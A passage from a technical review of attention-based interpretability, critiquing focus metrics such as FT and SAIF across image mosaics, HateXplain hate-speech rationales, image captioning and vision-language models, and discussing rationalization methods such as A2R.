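Pandey and colleagues conclude that methods designed to encourage sparsity help interpretability. The raw-pixel results for sparsemax fit this well, since FT rose by nearly 12 points with no loss of accuracy, but the rest of the table does not. The entropy penalty made the weights sparser in both halves without improving FT. With the inner layer, sparsemax was no better than softmax, and spherical softmax had the highest FT despite having the least sparse weights. On their two-dimensional data, sparsemax had much lower entropy than softmax (0.39 against 0.68) but slightly lower FT (77.1% against 77.8%). Something other than sparsity seems to explain at least part of the improvement.

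### Why sparse weights can be in the wrong place

None of these methods uses information about where the foreground is. The entropy penalty is equally low whether all the weight is on the bird or on a frog. If a frog has a weight of 0.4 and the bird has 0.3, the quickest way to reduce the entropy is to shift weight to the frog. Only the classification loss can shift weight towards the bird, and it has little influence once the prediction is confident.

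Another problem with sparsemax is that a segment with a weight of exactly zero has a zero gradient, because a small change in its score has no effect on the average. If the bird gets zero weight in one mosaic, the focus model learns nothing about the bird from that mosaic. It can then improve only through other mosaics in which a similar bird still has some weight.

Sparse weights may also be less faithful in networks whose internal vectors mix information from the whole input. In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) studied text classifiers with an adjustable version of sparsemax. On film reviews, sparser attention correlated less with the importance of the input words. The researchers suggest that the network may respond to sparse attention by redistributing information among its internal vectors, so that a few vectors represent many words. A sparse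 map would then not show how much of the text the network used.

Sparsity sometimes reveals a clear mechanism. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) compares two small transformers that both add two-digit numbers correctly. The standard model's attention is scattered, while the sparse model attends first to the two digits it has to add, and then to the carried digit only if there is one. Each step of the addition needs only a few known inputs, as in a mosaic.

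### When FT and SAIF disagree

Sparsity affects SAIF much more directly than FT, so methods can rank differently on the two measures. Suppose one model gives the foreground the largest weight in 91% of mosaics, and that weight is always 0.6. Another does so in 80% of mosaics, always with a weight of 0.95. If all the answers are right and confident, the first model has the higher FT, but its SAIF is zero while the second's is 80%.

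In the raw-pixel results, spherical softmax has a higher FT than hard attention. But its entropy corresponds to an even spread over about 2.9 segments, compared with 1.07 for hard attention, so hard attention might well have the higher SAIF. FT also compares scores, whereas SAIF uses weights, so under spherical softmax a background segment with a large negative score could have the highest weight in a mosaic that counts as a success under FT.

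The score lead needed to reach the 0.8 threshold also depends on the attention function. When the background segments have equal scores, softmax needs the foreground score to exceed them by 2.8 with five segments and 4.3 with twenty, while sparsemax needs leads of only 0.75 and 0.79. A comparison of SAIF between the two functions would partly measure this difference in scale.

### Interlocking

Hard selection has another weakness, which *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* calls interlocking. In the paper's two-sentence game, if the selector (the counterpart of a focus model) and the classifier both start on the worse sentence, they stay there.

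Treating the game's payoffs as losses shows how hard it is to get out. Let $a_1$ be the probability of selecting the better sentence. The average loss is the lower of two values, the first for a classifier fitted to the better sentence and the second for one fitted to the worse:

$$\min\big(a_1 + 20(1-a_1),\ 10a_1 + 2(1-a_1)\big)$$

The loss is 2 at $a_1 = 0$ and 1 at $a_1 = 1$, but it rises to 7.3 in between, at $a_1 = 2/3$. Gradient descent won't cross that hill to reach the lower loss at $a_1 = 1$.

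The paper proves that this shape is general. With hard attention, the expected loss for a fixed classifier is a linear function of the selection probabilities. The lowest loss across classifiers is therefore the minimum of a set of linear functions, which is always concave. A concave function can have a local minimum at every corner, where the selector always makes the same choice. For soft attention, the paper proves that the loss is convex, but only under strong assumptions about the classifier.

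Sparsemax doesn't solve the problem. The paper argues that the classifier never receives sentences with zero weight, so it remains bad at using them, and training therefore doesn't push the selector to give them weight again.

### Training soft and hard classifiers together

The paper's remedy, A2R (attention-to-rationale), runs soft and hard selection side by side instead of in sequence. It has one selector and two classifiers.

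1. The selector assigns an attention weight to each part of the text.
2. The soft classifier receives the whole text, averaged with those weights.
3. The hard classifier receives only the parts with the highest weights.
4. The selector and the soft classifier train to reduce the soft classifier's loss plus a penalty for disagreement between the two classifiers. The hard classifier trains to reduce its own loss plus the same penalty.
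5. After training, only the hard classifier makes predictions, so unselected text can't enter it.

The selector mainly follows the soft loss, so it can move away from a bad choice more easily. The penalty discourages it from relying on a mixture that the hard classifier can't reproduce.

To test this, the paper deliberately caused interlocking in beer reviews, where the first sentence usually describes the beer's appearance and says nothing about its aroma or feel in the mouth. In one experiment, a punctuation mark added to the first sentence matched the correct aroma label 80% of the time. The standard method then selected the first sentence in 99.9% of reviews. Its selections had an overlap (F1 score) of 3.4% with the words people had marked, yet its accuracy was 83.3%. A2R had an overlap of 53.2% and an accuracy of 85.8%, so accuracy alone would barely have revealed the problem.

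A2R doesn't always recover from a bad start. After the classifier had trained on first sentences alone for 20 epochs, A2R still selected the first sentence in 97% of reviews on the palate task. Training the selector on the soft loss alone, without the disagreement penalty, didn't help. The paper suggests that the classifier's gradient had already become too small, much as it does when soft attention stalls. The same could happen to a hybrid, because it also relies on its soft stage to find a good starting point.

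The paper also tried a schedule similar to the hybrid's, starting with no disagreement penalty to give soft attention more freedom and raising the penalty to full strength by the tenth epoch. The results were slightly worse in almost every setting. This suggests that starting with soft attention doesn't always help, though it isn't a direct test of hybrid attention because A2R's selector never switches to the hard loss.

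### What came after A2R

Later work has been less favourable to A2R. *Interlock-Free Multi-Aspect Rationalization for Text Classification* (2022) objects that A2R isn't guaranteed to escape interlocking and requires tuning the strength of its penalty. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) adds that methods in this family select poor rationales when they use pretrained language models.

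In *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) compared A2R with the plain selector and classifier it was meant to improve. They scored how well each method ranked the words that people had marked, with 1 being perfect. On film reviews, A2R scored 0.474 and the plain method 0.516. On abstracts about invasive species, they scored 0.268 and 0.272, not far above the 0.220 for random rankings.

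Their own method scored 0.567 and 0.445. It avoids interlocking by training the classifier on the full text, so a bad selection can't disrupt its training. The same network learns to mark the words that support its answer by checking how its prediction changes when only those words remain or when they are missing. The method loses A2R's main guarantee, because the classifier reads everything and could be using words the network didn't mark.

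Dai and Goebel kept the hard selection and added a teacher, a large model that first learns to select patches and classify them. A smaller model then learns to imitate both its selections and its classifications. They also moved gradually from soft to hard selection during training by lowering a temperature that controls how sharp the selection probabilities are. On CIFAR-10 photographs, with about 15% of the patches selected, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 79.7% to 93.6%, and the standard deviation between runs fell from 5.4 points to 0.3.

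Those results don't show whether the selections are in the right place. Dai and Goebel chose not to compare them with human annotations, reasoning that a faithful selection can reveal a bias that no person would have marked. But their selector reads the whole picture, so it could pass the answer to the classifier through its choice of patches. They acknowledge this risk and expect the teacher to limit it, but if the teacher encodes answers this way, the student could learn to do the same. Mosaics with known foregrounds would help settle this.

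Newer image models also show the race between focus and classification. *EVA* (2026) describes models that classify a photograph from a sequence of small glimpses, and reports that stronger image features can raise accuracy while the choice of where to look collapses. With good enough features, the classifier depends less on informative glimpses. To counter this, *EVA* controls the randomness of the glimpses according to the model's prediction error and limits how much the low-level sampling affects the final classifier.

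## Measuring focus in text and image captions

In a mosaic, the evidence is a single segment, and the experimenter knows where it is. In a social media post it may be half a dozen words, and in a photograph it may be an object that fills much of the frame. People have to mark such evidence by hand, and they don't always mark the same thing. To calculate SAIF on real data, Vashisht and Ramaswamy add up the attention on everything marked, so the foreground focus score becomes

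$$a_z = \sum_{j \in R} a_j$$

where $R$ is the set of marked words or image patches. The larger $R$ is, the higher this sum will be by chance.

### HateXplain and its rationales

Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) collected 20,148 English posts from the social networks Twitter and Gab for *HateXplain*, a dataset of hate speech. Three annotators labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and the majority label was kept. Mathew and colleagues set aside the 919 posts on which all three disagreed, leaving 5,935 hateful, 5,480 offensive and 7,814 normal posts.

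For each hateful or offensive post, two or three annotators also highlighted a rationale, the words that justified the label. The average post has 23.4 words and the average rationale has 5.5. The annotators who highlighted a post were not always the ones who had labelled it, so some may have been justifying a label they hadn't chosen.

The right place to look is therefore less certain than in a mosaic. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that annotators' agreement on rationales was 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A researcher can count as evidence only the words that most annotators highlighted, or every word that anyone highlighted. Suppose a model puts 0.65 of its attention on words that most annotators highlighted and another 0.25 on words that only one highlighted. Its focus score is 0.65 under the first rule, which fails the usual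 threshold of 0.8, and 0.90 under the second, which passes. Vashisht and Ramaswamy don't say which rule they used.

### Long rationales pass more easily

A model that gives every word the same weight has a focus score equal to the rationale's share of the post. For a post and rationale of average length, the score is 5.5/23.4, or 0.23. If only one word in that post were marked, the score would be 0.04. In a six-word post with five marked words, the score is 0.83, so the post passes the focus threshold even though the model doesn't favor any word.

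Long rationales also reduce the lead that the marked words need. If a post has $m$ words, and the $k$ words of the rationale all score $d$ higher than the rest, the rationale gets more than 0.8 of the attention when $d > \ln(4(m-k)/k)$. For a post of 23 words:

| Words in the rationale | Focus score with equal attention | Lead needed to pass 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 2.7 |
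| 12 | 0.52 | 1.3 |
| 19 | 0.83 | None |

One could correct for this by using $(a_z - k/m)/(1 - k/m)$, which is 0 for equal attention and 1 when all the attention is on the rationale. The six-word post would then score 0.

The sum also ignores how attention is spread within the rationale. A weight of 0.85 on one word of a five-word rationale counts the same as 0.17 on each word. SAIF therefore measures whether attention stays inside the evidence but not how much of the evidence it covers, and a model can do much better at one than the other. In a model that Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) trained in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, 94% of the highlighted words were in the rationale, but the model highlighted only 58% of the rationale's words.

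### Posts with no rationale

The annotators highlighted nothing in normal posts, which are 40.6% of the labelled data. Vashisht and Ramaswamy don't say how they counted these posts, and the highest possible SAIF depends on it.

| Treatment of normal posts | Their focus score | Highest possible SAIF |
|---|---|---|
| Count the empty rationale as it is | 0 | 59.4% |
| Leave them out | None | 100% |
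| Treat every word as evidence | 1 | 100% |

The last treatment resembles the dataset's own convention, in which Mathew and colleagues give every word in a normal post the same target weight when they train attention to match the rationales. But this treatment would let a model that always answers "normal" with high confidence reach a SAIF of 40.6%. Eilertsen and colleagues avoid the problem by training attention on rationales only for hateful and offensive posts, as do Qureshi, Khan and colleagues (2026) in *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*.

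The published results make the last treatment unlikely. Under it, every normal post that a model classified correctly and confidently would count towards SAIF. One of the soft-attention models has a SAIF of 4.6%, so it could have been confidently right on at most 11% of normal posts. That would be surprisingly low for a method that usually gives confident answers. The results don't show which of the other two treatments was used. If all normal posts counted as failures, a model with a SAIF of 21.6% would have succeeded on 36% of the hateful and offensive posts.

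The measure fits normal posts poorly, however they are counted. A post is normal because nothing in it is hateful or offensive, so no particular words are evidence for the label. Recognising the class by elimination is therefore correct here, although it was a failure of focus in the mosaic experiments.

### Results for two text models

Vashisht and Ramaswamy trained two kinds of model on HateXplain. In the first, each word has an embedding, a vector of 100 numbers that is the same in every post. In the second, a small self-attention layer mixes information between the words before the focus model scores them. All figures are percentages.

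| Model | Measure | Hard | Soft | Hybrid | Marginal-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain embeddings | SAIF | 2.7 | 4.6 | 21.6 | 22.6 |
| | Accuracy | 54.3 | 51.6 | 54.6 | 54.6 |
| With self-attention | SAIF | 23.4 | 9.2 | 24.6 | 19.2 |
| | Accuracy | 49.8 | 49.6 | 49.0 | 44.7 |

With plain embeddings, the hybrid's SAIF is 17 points higher than soft attention's, and its accuracy is 3 points higher. With self-attention, its SAIF is 15 points higher and its accuracy is about the same. These results are the best evidence for the hybrid outside mosaics, but hard attention alone does nearly as well with self-attention. If the test set was a tenth of the data, as is usual for HateXplain, sampling error could easily explain the 1.2-point difference between it and the hybrid.

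Hard attention with plain embeddings should be predicting from a single word, yet it was right more often than soft attention, which averages all the words. Single words can be informative in this dataset. According to Mathew and colleagues, 30% of hateful posts contain at least one of the three most common content words in hateful rationales, and the equivalent figure for offensive posts is 47%. But hard attention's SAIF was only an eighth of the hybrid's, although both use the same prediction rule and have nearly equal accuracy. Hard attention may have selected words outside the rationale, spread its weight too widely or given correct answers with low confidence. The bound that links its accuracy to its focus can't be used here because the other words in a post are not independent of its label.

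None of these models is good at the task. Always answering "normal" would be right for 40.6% of posts. The models that Mathew and colleagues tested in 2020 had accuracies from 59.5% to 69.8%. Progress since then has been slow, and the best three-class result that Muscato and colleagues report in 2026 is 70.4%. Qureshi and colleagues reach 80%, but they merge the hateful and offensive classes, which makes the task easier. With thresholds of 0.8, SAIF can't exceed accuracy, so even with perfect focus, Vashisht and Ramaswamy's models would have had a SAIF below 55%. The hybrid might not help a model with 70% accuracy as much.

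A more accurate model doesn't necessarily have better focus. Mathew and colleagues trained BERT, a pretrained transformer, to match its attention to the rationales. Its accuracy rose from 69.0% to 69.8%, but the overlap between its attention and the rationales (token F1) fell from 0.50 to 0.41. Eilertsen and colleagues trained a single attention head in the middle of the network, which raised the overlap to 0.65, with an accuracy of 69.6%.

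The evidence that this made the attention more faithful is mixed. Comprehensiveness was slightly worse than ordinary BERT's (0.42 against 0.45) and sufficiency slightly better (−0.01 against 0.06). Eilertsen and colleagues got similar results whichever head they trained in layers 6 to 11, which suggests that almost any head can be trained to produce a plausible map without changing much else. If a model trained this way had a high SAIF, that would partly be because it had learned to reproduce the annotators' highlighting.

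### What self-attention does to the weights

With plain embeddings, a hard-attention model that selects the word "vermin" must give the same answer to "they are vermin" and "stop treating them like vermin". With self-attention, it can give the two posts different answers because of the leak through mixed features described earlier.

To see how large the leak can be, suppose a simplified case in which self-attention makes each position's vector in a ten-word post half the word itself and half the average of all ten words. The focus model then puts 0.9 of its weight on the position of the only marked word. That word's share of the classifier's input is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.5. The post passes the focus threshold even though the other half of the input comes from unmarked words.

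The mixing may also explain why hard attention's SAIF rose from 2.7% to 23.4%. When a single position can represent the whole post, the classifier can label the post confidently from that position alone. If so, SAIF rose even though the weights became a poorer guide to which words mattered.

### The 2022 caption test

Before they turned to mosaics, Pandey and colleagues tested Xu and colleagues' captioning model on COCO, a collection of photographs with captions and boxes around objects of 80 kinds. The model trained only on the photographs and captions, so the boxes provided an independent check.

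Whenever the model produced a word for one of the objects, they enlarged its 14 by 14 attention map to the size of the photograph and compared it with the object's box. The measure was the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 if the attention is spread evenly over the box and zero elsewhere. If the box covers exactly $b$ patches, the cosine is

$$\frac{\sum_{j \in \text{box}} a_j}{\sqrt{b}\,\sqrt{\sum_j a_j^2}}$$

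The model's attention averaged 0.54, while maps with equal weight on 20 random patches averaged 0.24. Pandey and colleagues also made a sharper version of the model's map, with equal weight on its top 20 patches and none elsewhere, but it scored lower than the original, at 0.43.

Sharpening lowered the score because the cosine rewards covering the whole box. Here are some made-up maps for an object whose box covers 80 of the 196 patches:

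| Attention map | Weight inside the box | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| All on one patch in the box | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| Even over 20 patches in the box | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 70% even over the box, 30% even over the rest | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Even over the whole photograph | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| Even over 20 random patches | 0.41 on average | 0.20 on average |

Twenty patches can't score above 0.50 here, even if all of them are on the object. SAIF with a threshold of 0.8 would rank the maps very differently, because the first two would pass on focus, while the third would fail despite having by far the highest cosine.

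The table also shows that random patches are too easy a baseline for the full map. A flat map, which locates nothing, scores three times as high. Pandey and colleagues don't report a flat map's score, but one can estimate it from the 0.24 for random patches. If they enlarged the maps by copying each patch's weight to all its pixels, a flat map would average about 0.75, well above the model's 0.54. If they interpolated between patches, the estimate falls to roughly 0.5, and further smoothing would lower it more. They describe their enlargement method only as standard, so it isn't clear that the model beat a flat map.

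Comparing the top 20 patches with 20 random ones is fairer because both maps are equally sparse. The top patches scored 0.43 and the random ones 0.24, which is good evidence that the model's strongest attention fell on the objects more often than chance. Some of the difference could still come from a tendency to attend to the middle of the photograph, where objects tend to be. A baseline of 20 central patches would have tested that.

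The link between words and boxes also introduces errors. Pandey and colleagues chose the words for each object by hand. They count "surfer" as a word for a surfboard and "catcher" as one for a baseball glove, so a model scores lower for attending to the person, even though that is a sensible region to use. They also list "animal" under nine categories.

### SAIF for captions

The 2023 version replaces the cosine with the summed attention inside the box. A caption has a separate attention map for each word, so the measure also needs a rule for choosing one:

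1. Take the words associated with an object in the photograph.
2. Find the step in the caption where the model gave one of these words its highest probability. That probability is $s_y$.
3. Add up the attention inside the object's box at the same step. That sum is $a_z$.

For the caption "a man riding a wave on a surfboard", the rule would probably select the last step for the surfboard. If "surfboard" had a probability of 0.62 at that step and 0.45 of the attention was inside the box, the pair would be (0.45, 0.62). The rule selects the step where $s_y$ is highest, which may not be the step where $a_z$ is highest. It also scores objects that the caption never mentions, whereas Vashisht and Ramaswamy's main description covers only objects whose words the model produces. They don't say whether unmentioned objects count as failures.

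They lowered both thresholds from 0.8 to 0.3 because of the large vocabulary and the large number of patches. The vocabulary is a sound reason, because the model chooses between 8,733 words, and "man", "guy" and "person" may split the probability even when the model has recognised the object. The number of patches is a weaker reason, because the focus score sums over all the patches in the box, and a large object covers many of them.

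With a threshold of 0.3, SAIF no longer measures what its name suggests, because a case can pass with almost 70% of the attention outside the box and another word more than twice as likely as the right one. If the object covers more than 30% of the photograph, or at least 59 patches, a map that spreads attention evenly still meets the focus threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, the object would have to cover at least 157 patches for such a map to pass.

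SAIF was 11.1% for hard attention, 23.2% for soft attention and 24.2% for the hybrid. Vashisht and Ramaswamy report no result for marginal-likelihood attention, which is impractical for captions. They report BLEU-4, the BLEU score for sequences of up to four words, instead of accuracy. It was 10.4 for hard attention, 20.9 for soft attention and 20.4 for the hybrid. BLEU-4 is not a share of correct answers, so it is not an upper limit on SAIF, and the ratio of the two would be meaningless.

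The hybrid gained 1 point of SAIF over soft attention and lost half a point of BLEU-4, but without error bars neither change means much. The low threshold may have hidden a larger effect. On mosaics, the hybrid's hard stage can raise intermediate foreground weights above 0.8, but a weight of 0.5 already passes a threshold of 0.3, so raising it further doesn't increase SAIF. Hard attention's low SAIF is also hard to interpret because its captions were much worse. It may have scored low mainly because it gave the right words too little probability.

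### Which comparisons are legitimate

The hybrid's SAIF is 24.6% on HateXplain with self-attention and 24.2% on captions, but the two figures are barely comparable. On HateXplain, 80% of the attention must be on words that make up about a quarter of the post on average, while on captions 30% must be inside a box of any size. The hybrid's 59.0% on five-segment CIFAR-10 mosaics also doesn't show that it focuses better on pictures than on text, because the mosaic models were much more accurate and every mosaic has a foreground.

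SAIF can fairly compare training methods when the task, test cases, marked evidence and thresholds are the same. The two HateXplain models also meet these conditions, so SAIF can compare how often their attention falls on the rationale, but not how well their attention weights indicate which words each model used.

The direction of a difference in SAIF can be compared across tasks, with some caution. The hybrid's reported SAIF was higher than soft attention's in six of the seven settings that Vashisht and Ramaswamy tested, although the CIFAR-100 result with five segments is unreliable and the caption scores are very close. The sizes of the differences are not comparable, because the 15-point difference on HateXplain and the 1-point difference on captions were measured with different thresholds and different amounts of evidence. Comparing sizes would require SAIF at matching thresholds, the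 score of a flat map on each task, and separate results for small and large pieces of evidence.

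## Attention and correct answers in vision-language models

Xu and colleagues' captioning model produced one attention map per word, but a current vision-language model can produce a thousand. Its vision encoder turns the image into vectors, one per patch, and a language model processes these in the same sequence as the words of the question. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model that many studies use, the language model has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, so it produces 1,024 maps over 576 image patches for every word it generates. SAIF requires a single attention vector, and none of these is the obvious choice.

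### Why the measure doesn't transfer directly

In the focus-classify model, the classifier receives only the weighted average. A transformer has no such bottleneck. Each layer adds the output of its heads to a running vector for every position, so information can bypass any particular head, and evidence from the image can reach the answer through the text. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) traces such a route in models that judge safety. It blocks attention from the last position to the words after the evidence. Blocking it in the 20 most influential heads removed much more of the effect than blocking it in 20 random heads from the same layers. A map of the last position's attention to the image would not show this route.

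Each head also divides its attention weight between image and text, so a head that puts all of its image weight on the right patch may still give that patch very little of its total weight.

Attention sinks are tokens (words or patches in the sequence) that attract a lot of weight without carrying evidence. *See What You Are Told* (2025) found image patches that act as sinks and contribute much less to the model's internal vectors than other patches do. A head multiplies each token's weight by a value vector that it computes from the token, and *VisiPruner* (2025) reports that these vectors are unusually small for sinks. If a sink has a weight of 0.5 and a value vector of length 0.1, it contributes 0.05, while evidence with a weight of 0.2 and a value vector of length 1 contributes 0.2, even though the attention map shows more weight on the sink. In one *VisiPruner* example, the visual sinks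 held 0.053 of the attention, and when the researchers removed them, 0.051 moved to sinks in the text. According to *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026), the vectors of visual sinks are nearly the same from one image to the next, so they can hold little information about any particular image.

### The choices a SAIF-style score would require

Let $A_j^{\ell,h}$ be the weight that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to token $j$ when the model produces its answer. A foreground focus score could then be

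$$a_z = \frac{\sum_{(\ell,h)\in H}\ \sum_{j\in R} A_j^{\ell,h}}{\sum_{(\ell,h)\in H}\ \sum_{j\in V} A_j^{\ell,h}}$$

where $H$ is the set of heads that count, $R$ is the set of patches that people marked as the evidence, and $V$ is the set of tokens over which the weights should sum to 1.

The choice of $V$ alone can determine whether a case passes. Suppose a head gives 90% of its weight to text, 5% to the evidence, 4% to visual sinks and 1% to the rest of the image. The focus score is 0.05 if $V$ is the whole input, 0.50 if $V$ is the image, and 0.83 if $V$ is the image without the sinks.

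The choice of $H$ matters just as much. *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads* (2025) found that three heads are enough to locate an object that a phrase refers to. If three of 1,024 heads put 0.9 of their image attention on an object that covers 5% of the image, and the others spread theirs evenly, the average over all heads is 0.052, compared with 0.05 for a flat map. Choosing the heads that best match the marked boxes would avoid this, but the images used to choose them have to be separate from those used for evaluation, because the best of 1,024 heads will score well on the images used to select it even if only by chance.

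The evaluator also has to choose which output word's attention to measure. For a yes-or-no question, that word is the answer, but a longer answer has several candidates, and a model that reasons in text first may attend to the evidence long before it answers. The true-class score $s_y$ has a similar problem when several wordings are correct, as with captions.

### Attention on the evidence, and a wrong answer

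In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether vision-language models give wrong answers because their attention misses the evidence. They used VisualCoT, a dataset of questions about images in which people have drawn boxes around the evidence. In their examples from LLaVA-1.5-7B, the first layer spread its attention almost evenly over the image, while layers 16 to 26 concentrated on small regions that matched the boxes. They then averaged attention across the dataset, separately for right and wrong answers. In several model families, deeper layers gave image patches containing the evidence much more attention than other patches, even when the answer was wrong.

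Attention finds the evidence much better in some layers than in others. The table shows the percentage chance that an evidence patch gets more attention than another patch, where 50 is random. The last column uses the 10% of layers that did best on a small annotated sample.

| Model | First half of layers | Second half | Selected layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 59.4 | 79.5 | 85.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 51.3 | 67.6 | 79.1 |
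| Gemma 3 4B | 56.5 | 65.9 | 80.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.4 | 68.1 | 81.2 |

These are ranking scores, so they are closer to FT than to SAIF. If the evidence covers 5% of the image and each evidence patch gets five times as much weight as any other patch, the ranking is perfect but $a_z$ is only 0.21. For $a_z$ to reach a threshold of 0.8, each evidence patch would need 76 times as much weight as any other. Averages over wrong answers also don't show how many of those answers had good focus. A high average could come from moderate focus in every case or excellent focus in half.

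Liu and colleagues then took the attention map from the selected layers, removed isolated spikes and smoothed it. They used this map to darken the parts of the image that received little attention, down to about half their brightness. The model answered the question again with the new image. On four datasets that mostly require reading text in images, the share of exactly correct answers rose in all eight models, by 5.7 points on average and by 11.1 points in LLaVA-NeXT 7B.

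LLaVA-NeXT's gain, the largest, is weak evidence that the model itself had found the relevant part of the image. Liu and colleagues used attention from Qwen2.5-VL to make the highlighted images for the LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5 models because of memory problems with those models. The four models that used attention from their own family gained between 4.6 and 6.5 points. This is decent evidence that their attention contained location information that their first answers hadn't fully used, though darkening distracting parts of an image might help any model, wherever the attention map comes from.

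### Sharp attention isn't the same as well-placed attention

In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) tested a different property, the shape of the attention map after averaging over heads. They measured the map's entropy and the number of separate high-attention regions beyond the first in LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B.

On 3,090 questions, neither entropy nor the number of extra regions predicted whether the answer was right. Their correlations with correctness were −0.012 and 0.001, with 95% intervals of about ±0.035. But masking the 30% of patches with the most attention reduced accuracy by 8.2 points in LLaVA and 11.3 in PaliGemma. Mann and colleagues conclude that attention is necessary for extracting visual features but doesn't indicate whether the model will interpret them correctly. They don't report how much masking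 random patches reduces accuracy, so it isn't clear how much of the drop was due to losing the most-attended patches in particular.

The correlations are of little use for judging focus as SAIF defines it, because neither measure uses the location of the evidence. A thousand of the 3,090 questions also require counting objects, for which attention to several separate regions may be correct. In one case, a photograph showed three baseball players and the attention formed three regions, but the model answered "Four" with a probability of 0.92. The right answer therefore had a probability of at most 0.08, which would put the case in the bottom-right corner of a focus-prediction heat map.

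Mann and colleagues also sorted cases from LLaVA by hand. In about 15% of its failures, attention was focused tightly on the relevant object, such as when it was solely on a chair but the model answered "No" to "Is there a chair?" In about 22% of correct cases, attention was scattered, mostly for questions about the whole scene, such as whether it was a rainy day. With cases like these, the overall correlation between focused attention and correct answers could well be near zero.

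These percentages are rough. The appendix describes the sample as 100 failures, which can't include any correct cases, and attributes them to a benchmark that tests only whether objects are present, so a question about rain doesn't belong in it. When the correct answer is that an object is absent, the image also has no correct region to attend to.

Attention contains some information about correctness. A small neural network given LLaVA's attention maps from all 32 layers ranked a right answer above a wrong one 72.5% of the time, compared with about 50% for the shape measures. A similar test on the model's internal vectors reached 95.6%. A person looking at a heatmap is unlikely to see what the first network learned from the maps.

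*Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports the same correlations a month later, from the same three models and 3,090 questions, so it isn't an independent replication. It states more explicitly than the earlier paper that its contribution is the comparison across layers and model families, and it doesn't claim to have discovered that attention can be unfaithful. It also gives more prominence to a rival signal, agreement among ten sampled answers, which had a correlation of 0.43 with correctness.

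### When prior knowledge or text wins

A model that attends to the right place may still give the wrong answer because it relies on what it already knows. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered familiar images, for instance by adding a third leg to a bird or a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo. Five then-leading models were right about every original image. On the altered images, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers were the familiar but wrong ones.

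Vo and colleagues checked whether the visual information was available, though they didn't measure attention. A simple classifier trained on the output of vision encoders counted the legs correctly 95.26% of the time. The internals of the models they tested for accuracy aren't public, so this result must come from other models. It suggests that the information can be present in the language model's input without determining the answer. Removing the background raised average accuracy to 38.14%, even though the evidence itself was unchanged. As with Liu and colleagues' darkened images, this helped by weakening what competed with the evidence.

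Text in the prompt can also override the image. In *The Illusion of Grounding*, Basavaraj and Chandel (2026) gave four open models an image with either a correct document or one that contradicted the image. The models were right 92.5% to 94.2% of the time with the correct document and 24% to 54% of the time with the misleading one.

Here, the answer was more likely to follow the false text when a smaller share of attention went to the image. When a case where the answer followed the text was compared with one where it followed the image, the share was lower in the first case 69% to 77% of the time, depending on the model. In InternVL3 and Qwen2-VL, the two models that followed the image more often, the late layers put about 4 percentage points more of their attention on the image when the document was misleading. Basavaraj and Chandel draw no causal conclusion from this, but it matters for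 the design of a score. Dividing by the total attention on the image makes maps easier to compare, but would discard the quantity that predicted the answer.

They also found that a model can ignore both sources. They paired each conflict with its reverse, so that if one image showed a dog and the text said "cat", the other showed a cat and the text said "dog". In 28% to 41% of pairs, the model gave the same answer both times. It was right about one image in each such pair, but apparently because it preferred that answer.

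### The findings in the four outcomes

Such answers may be right answers with the wrong focus, as are some of Mann and colleagues' cases of scattered attention. But scattered attention isn't always a failure. For a question about the weather, the whole image may be the evidence, and the model would wrongly lose points under a score that requires a small foreground.

The studies disagree about how often models attend to the right evidence when they answer incorrectly. *Magnifying What Matters* (2026), which tests models on text rendered as images, supports Liu and colleagues. In newer models, including GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, attention to the evidence was only modestly lower for wrong answers than for right ones, and it stayed well above attention to the rest of the input. *Mind's Eye* (2026) found a larger difference on multiple-choice visual puzzles. Models gave more attention to the correct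 option than to the distractors when they were right, but when they were wrong, they gave statistically indistinguishable amounts to the correct option and the one they chose.

The tasks may explain this. A question about a document often names what to look for, so a model can find the right line and still misread it. In a visual puzzle, the main difficulty is identifying the correct option, so a model that hasn't solved the puzzle has no basis for focusing on it. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026), which asks models to describe differences between images, reports both kinds of error. In some cases the model hardly attended to the region that differed, and in others it attended to that region but described it wrongly.

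Even when the focus is right, a wrong answer can have several causes. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, separate some of them without using attention maps. If a model is wrong about where an insect lives, for example, they check whether it can confirm the insect's name and reject three false ones. If it can, they ask the question again with the name included. A right answer then suggests that the model had stored the fact but couldn't retrieve it from the picture. Including the name resembles giving a mosaic classifier the bird picture alone.

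### Did the studies read the wrong heads?

These results may mean that attention locates the evidence but doesn't indicate whether the answer is correct. Alternatively, a good attention map would predict correctness, but the studies may have lost that map by averaging or taken it from the wrong heads.

The second reading explains some of the negative results. *AnswerMap* (2026) tests attention in Qwen3-VL-4B by asking the model to point at an object and checking whether its attention is high at that point. On one dataset, attention was higher at the chosen point than at a random point only 38% of the time for the "best" layer and 46% for the last layer, both worse than chance. The "best" layer can't have been the best on this measure, since the last layer scored higher. Attention sinks might also pull the score below 50%. The result shows that a poorly chosen attention map can be very misleading,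 but not that every head in the model is poor.

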